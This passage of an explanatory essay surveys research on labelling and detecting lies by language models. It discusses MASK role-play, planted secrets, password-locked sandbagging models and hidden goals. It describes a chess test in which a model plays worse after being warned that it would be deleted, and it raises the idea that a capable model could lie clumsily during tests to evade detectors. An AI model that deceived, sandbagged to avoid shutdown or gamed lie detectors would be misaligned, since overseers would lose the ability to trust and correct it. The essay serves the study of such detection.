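A benchmark can also mislabel role-play as deception. MASK, a benchmark from 2025, gives models a reason to contradict something they know. In one of its prompts, the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by describing its own rigid posture and steady voice, then assured the President that the documents were safe. MASK would label this dishonest, but the stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction, and novelists don't deceive anyone by writing false sentences. When the researchers asked Gemini who would most likely write such a prompt, it very often named an AI researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real users. But the question itself may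 have prompted that suspicion, so the answer doesn't prove that the model had noticed anything odd while playing the agent.

Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. An experimenter who knows this is false might label every later "I am Qwen" a lie. The researchers then told the model to stop role-playing and describe itself. Gemini nearly always dropped the characters from MASK when told this, but it kept claiming to be Qwen. If the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", the same request made Gemini give its real identity. The researchers conclude that the plain statement had changed the model's belief. However, the experiment doesn't fully rule out that the model believed neither prompt and only followed "You are Qwen" more persistently than "Pretend you are Qwen".

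### Five workarounds

Researchers could ignore intent and ask only whether the model states something it believes to be false. Such statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception, but Smith and colleagues point out that the label still depends on what the model believes. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase might know that its answers are wrong, or it might have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right.

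Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the reasoning states an intention to deceive, researchers can label the answer deceptive with little doubt. But this method labels any deception the model doesn't write down as honest. A detector could do well on such labels by recognising the vocabulary of scheming, so a good score wouldn't show whether it works on models that deceive without writing down their intention. Later models may also need less written reasoning to deceive, or may reason in code or without words.

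A third option is to plant a belief, for example by training a model on made-up documents that treat some claim as fact. Researchers must then check that the model believes the claim, which is as hard as checking any other belief. In 2025, Slocum and colleagues found that this kind of training works only sometimes, and less often for implausible claims. If the model also learns to hide the belief, researchers can't check for it by asking.

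Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying software agents at work, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. But suspicious behavior in natural settings has more alternative explanations, and in November 2025 they thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in such settings.

The remaining workaround is to train a detector on simple lies and hope that it generalizes to strategic ones. The objection is that nobody could show that it had generalized without labelled examples of strategic deception, and a developer would want that evidence before pausing a deployment because of the detector's output. This objection leaves open whether the workaround would succeed.

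### The circle

To label an answer dishonest, researchers have to know what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues, whose probe for the question "Did you lie?" appeared earlier, point out that showing a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so a test can only include lies that some method has already caught.

Suppose 100 models are each lying about a secret. Researchers confirm what 60 of them believe, because those models mention the secret in their written reasoning, and discard the other 40. A detector that reads the reasoning catches 57 of the 60 and would have caught 4 of the 40. The measured detection rate is 95%, but the rate for all 100 models is 61%.

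A guard can check whether the diamond is there without knowing what the predictor believes. But a false answer counts against an elicitation method only if the predictor had worked out the truth, so evaluating the method requires knowing what the predictor believed.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes an established way to learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely, which is to offer them a choice between a dollar if one happens and a dollar if the other does. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. Training rewards could replace money, but someone would have to know which event had happened to give the reward.

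Observing behaviour has a similar limitation. If a hungry dog walks past unattended food, we can infer that it hasn't noticed the food, because we know what it wants. Smith and colleagues note that we are usually unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. In a conversation, the model also only produces words, so when two of its statements conflict, no other action shows which one it believes.

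### Asking neutrally, then under pressure

One attempt to get round this asks a model a question neutrally, then again under pressure, and compares the answers. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study carried out with Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used this procedure to collect about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open models in 12 settings. In a chess setting, the prompt warned the model that its rating was 1160 and that its developers would delete it if the rating passed 1200. In the published example, the model found a mate in two without the warning but chose a different move with it. The procedure also includes a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to see whether the model persists. Here the model kept to the worse move, which makes it less likely that the move was a mistake.

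A contradiction can still arise by chance, because an unsure model may change its answer whenever the wording changes, sometimes towards the user's opinion and sometimes away from it. The researchers' first labels counted every change towards the user's opinion as flattery, although many were probably random. They therefore gave GPT-5 the correct answers and other background information and had it review the candidates. The review changed about 25% of the labels, and 46% in a setting that tested whether models favour their own earlier messages.

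GPT-5's instructions were to compare the content of each answer with the evidence and not to infer intent, so the evidence about belief still came from the neutral answer. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the setting, but most settings had only ten annotated examples. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

Training Gemma 3 models on the labels to recognise their own lies raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in the training. On other kinds, the AUC was between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Detectors generalised mainly between similar settings, such as two that both involved false claims of inability.

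When detectors disagree with the labels, either could be wrong. In one setting, worked examples taught the model that a star marks the correct answer. The model then chose a wrong answer that had a star and justified it without mentioning the star. The researchers labelled the justification a lie, but they acknowledge that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the reason for the choice. If so, the explanation is a confabulation, and training on such labels could not teach the model to report the real reason.

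A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, recognised its own lies with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked. The score may be this high partly because GPT-5 settled the labels by reading transcripts, and another capable language model reading the same transcripts would tend to agree with it.

### Checking the belief before scoring the detector

Cooney and colleagues first looked for evidence that models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They surveyed seven families of published models with planted secrets or hidden behaviours and found limited evidence for most of them. Cywiński and colleagues trained one of their gender models to treat the user as female, but it assumed that the user was male in 23% of new tasks.

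They then trained 13 models of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, using seven kinds of secret. These models discuss the secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Because training had included the reasoning, a model might have learned to recite it, so they also set tasks unlike the training examples. For instance, they disguised a maths problem as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. On such questions, the model that underperforms at maths still discussed doing so in its reasoning 94% of the time.

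A widely used probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also did worse on trained secrets, with its median balanced accuracy falling from 0.85 to 0.52. The best detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that their own checks favoured this detector, because they had kept only responses in which the reasoning revealed the belief. The example of the 60 models has the same distortion.

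The researchers tested 31 models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, on lies told on request. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is encouraging, but it is less certain here what the models believe. A model counts as knowing the answer to a trivia question if it answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Some of the prompts that ask for a lie involve role-play, which the researchers concede might lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief. They recommend this test mainly for comparing detectors.

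Ordinary errors in an answer key can also look like lies. The Liars' Bench dataset includes questions about dangerous subjects, and a model counts as lying if it answers correctly in a neutral setting but incorrectly when the user announces a harmful purpose. A language model that reviewed the source of these questions flagged 20% as having the wrong answer marked correct and another 10% as having several correct answers or none. People found a similar error rate in spot checks. In the dataset itself, the reviewer disagreed with the marked answer in 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. A model that departs from a wrong key may be right, so errors in the key will tend to be concentrated among the answers labelled as lies.

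Confessions are also unreliable as labels, because models sometimes confess to hidden behaviours they never learned. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many models with planted secrets, about four such behaviours. It confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

### Five kinds of dishonest model

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, spread the risk across five settings, each with its own evidence that the model knows better:

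| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows the truth |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Contradicts a fact when its assigned role gives it a reason to | It states the fact correctly without the pressure |
| Harm pressure | Picks the wrong answer when the user announces a harmful purpose | It picks the right answer when the wording is neutral |
| Password lock | Gets maths problems wrong unless a password is present | It solves the same problems with the password |
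| Secret instruction | Denies knowing about an encrypted instruction | It obeys new instructions in the same code |
| Hidden goal | Denies that it is trying to please the system that scores its answers | It sometimes reveals the goal when researchers write the start of its reply |

The techniques under test could not use labelled examples from these settings, since nobody would have such examples for a real hidden variable. Training on unrelated examples of honest confession raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Asking the model whether a transcript contained false statements detected lies with an average AUC of 0.82. Asking a model that had received the honesty training worked best, with an AUC of 0.88. Probes did worse in early tests, and the researchers dropped them.

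Wang and colleagues also argue that a model that became more truthful after honesty training must have known the answers already, because the confessions used in training contained no facts about the test questions. This partly avoids the circularity, because it infers knowledge from a change in accuracy and needs no labels for belief. But if a model doesn't improve, it may be ignorant or it may still be hiding what it knows. Honesty training produced honest answers about the hidden goal only 36% of the time, and the researchers don't know the highest possible score because they are unsure how well the model understands its own goal.

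There are more doubts about the password-locked model. Without the password, it might believe its wrong answers or have no settled belief. When the researchers had it write the user's next message, the imagined user pointed out a mistake after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the right ones. Asking it about quoted solutions distinguished right from wrong better, with an AUC of 0.87. The researchers describe the evidence that the model generally knows better as significant but not definitive.

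The 2025 and 2026 studies also define lying differently. Wang and colleagues count a false statement as a lie if the model generally knows better, even if it was confused at that moment. Cooney and colleagues count it only if the model knows it is lying in that context. Suppose the locked model fails to notice its mistakes whenever the password is missing. Its wrong answers would then be lies only under the broader definition. A probe that looks for awareness of lying would find nothing, which would be correct under the narrower definition but a failure under the broader one.

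A perfect score can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that represents the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. A detector built on this feature made no mistakes in the harm-pressure setting, but it would not help detect a lie about a goal.

### What would count as a belief

These studies infer beliefs mostly from what models write. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside the model, since researchers can inspect and alter every number in a network. They want to find a representation of truth, which is a mechanism that labels a sentence true or false, or assigns it a degree of confidence, and that helps determine what the model writes. They set out four conditions. Roughly, the representation should match the truth on subjects the model can be expected to know about (accuracy), its labels should fit together logically (coherence),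 it should work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and the model should rely on it when producing output (use). The more fully a representation meets these conditions, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

The conditions are a stronger test together than separately, because a feature can meet some and fail others. Contrast-Consistent Search, which selects for coherence, found a feature that distinguished "Banana" from "Shed". The multiple-choice feature is accurate on only one kind of question, so it lacks uniformity. A probe might also pick out a feature that is accurate and coherent but has no effect on the output.

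As with consistency checks, though, a representation of human beliefs could nearly meet all four conditions. It would fail only on accuracy, and only on the questions people get wrong, which are the ones nobody has labels for.

Philosophers disagree about whether belief requires such a representation. Smith and colleagues follow Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. On that view, an internal representation might be enough for belief but isn't necessary, so a model could still have beliefs even if a thorough search inside it found no such representation. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no representation that meets their conditions, and think that it would then probably not be very useful to say that the models have beliefs.

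### Questions without a definite answer

Sometimes there may be no fact for the label to record. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who arrives at the office and says they left their keycard at home. Several beliefs about where it is, such as on the bed, in the cupboard or in a coat pocket, would fit everything the person says and does, and there may be no deeper fact about which one they hold.

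The mismatch can be greater with a machine. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another, and an opponent can recognise and use this pattern. Yet the program's search may produce each of these moves separately, with nothing inside that represents a discovered attack. If someone asked whether the program had meant to play one, a direct translator would have nothing to translate. "Was the model lying?" may be a similar question. Hopkins and colleagues based their categories of lie on human intuitions, and suspect that these may not match anything the models represent.

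A test that allows only "yes" or "no" will label even the questions that have no definite answer. If a fifth of the questions are like this and their labels are arbitrary, a flawless method will agree with only half of those labels and score 90% overall. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about the diamond, which has a definite location.

### From planted secrets to learned ones

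Even when the label is right, a planted secret may poorly represent one that a model acquired by itself. Cooney and colleagues planted each secret with about 2,000 purpose-written questions, whereas a model in ordinary training learns from far more text and in many contexts. A network might store a planted fact in a simpler form than a learned one, which would make the planted fact easier to find. None of the studies described here tests this.

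Some evidence suggests that the way a secret gets into a model affects how easily it can be detected. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when the prompt told the model to keep the user's gender secret, but it did worse when the same secret was trained into the model. The training method also affected how easy the AuditBench models were to audit. If results differ between two artificial methods, they could differ again for a goal that emerged by accident. Cooney and colleagues accept that lying could arise at any stage of training and leave different traces each time. They add that their own models probably still resemble models following a prompt.

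A model that really lies could also try to evade detectors, which Cooney and colleagues did not train their models to do. They point out that a capable model might recognise a test of lie detection, lie clumsily during it and save subtler lies for later. A constructed test also leaves out the cases that matter most, where nobody has confirmed what the model believes. Karvonen and colleagues have a similar reservation about CHIVE, which mostly tests simple behaviour.

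### Combining standards with different flaws

Imperfect standards can still be useful. Cooney and colleagues sort the evidence that a model holds a belief into three kinds: what the model does, what researchers find inside it, and how they trained or prompted it. They don't claim that any one kind is enough, but several together could support a conclusion if their errors have different causes.

Suppose a positive result on either of two tests is three times as likely if the model holds the belief as if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, one positive result raises the probability to 75%. If the tests err independently, a second positive result raises the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If role-play would cause the same errors in both tests, the second result adds nothing and the probability stays at 75%. Adding standards therefore helps only to the extent that their flaws differ, as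 with the panels of judges.

The three lie-detection studies labelled lies in different ways, and in each, language models that read transcripts did about as well as specialised detectors or better. A flaw in only one set of labels couldn't explain all three results. But all three studies relied heavily on the text of transcripts to decide what was a lie, a shared flaw that would favour detectors that read text.

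How good the standard has to be also depends on its use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several for finding harmful behaviour, from a strong hope, that the detectors will support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal". For the weak hope, it may be enough to show that a detector helps catch models doing something harmful, whatever they believe, but the strong hope requires labels for what the model believes.

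Smith and colleagues suggest a test that needs no label for any single statement. Two equally skilled players play a game in which lying sometimes pays, and only one of them has a lie detector. Without it, each should win about half the games, so any advantage measures how much the detector helps. Winning 55 games out of 100 could easily be luck, but 550 out of 1,000 is about three standard errors above half. The detector might still help by exploiting the rules instead of detecting lies. In Werewolf, for example, the players secretly assigned to be werewolves have the most reason to lie, so a detector could succeed by guessing who is a werewolf. The models that Smith and colleagues tried might also struggle to lie without first writing down a plan, and a player who could read the plan would probably not need a detector.
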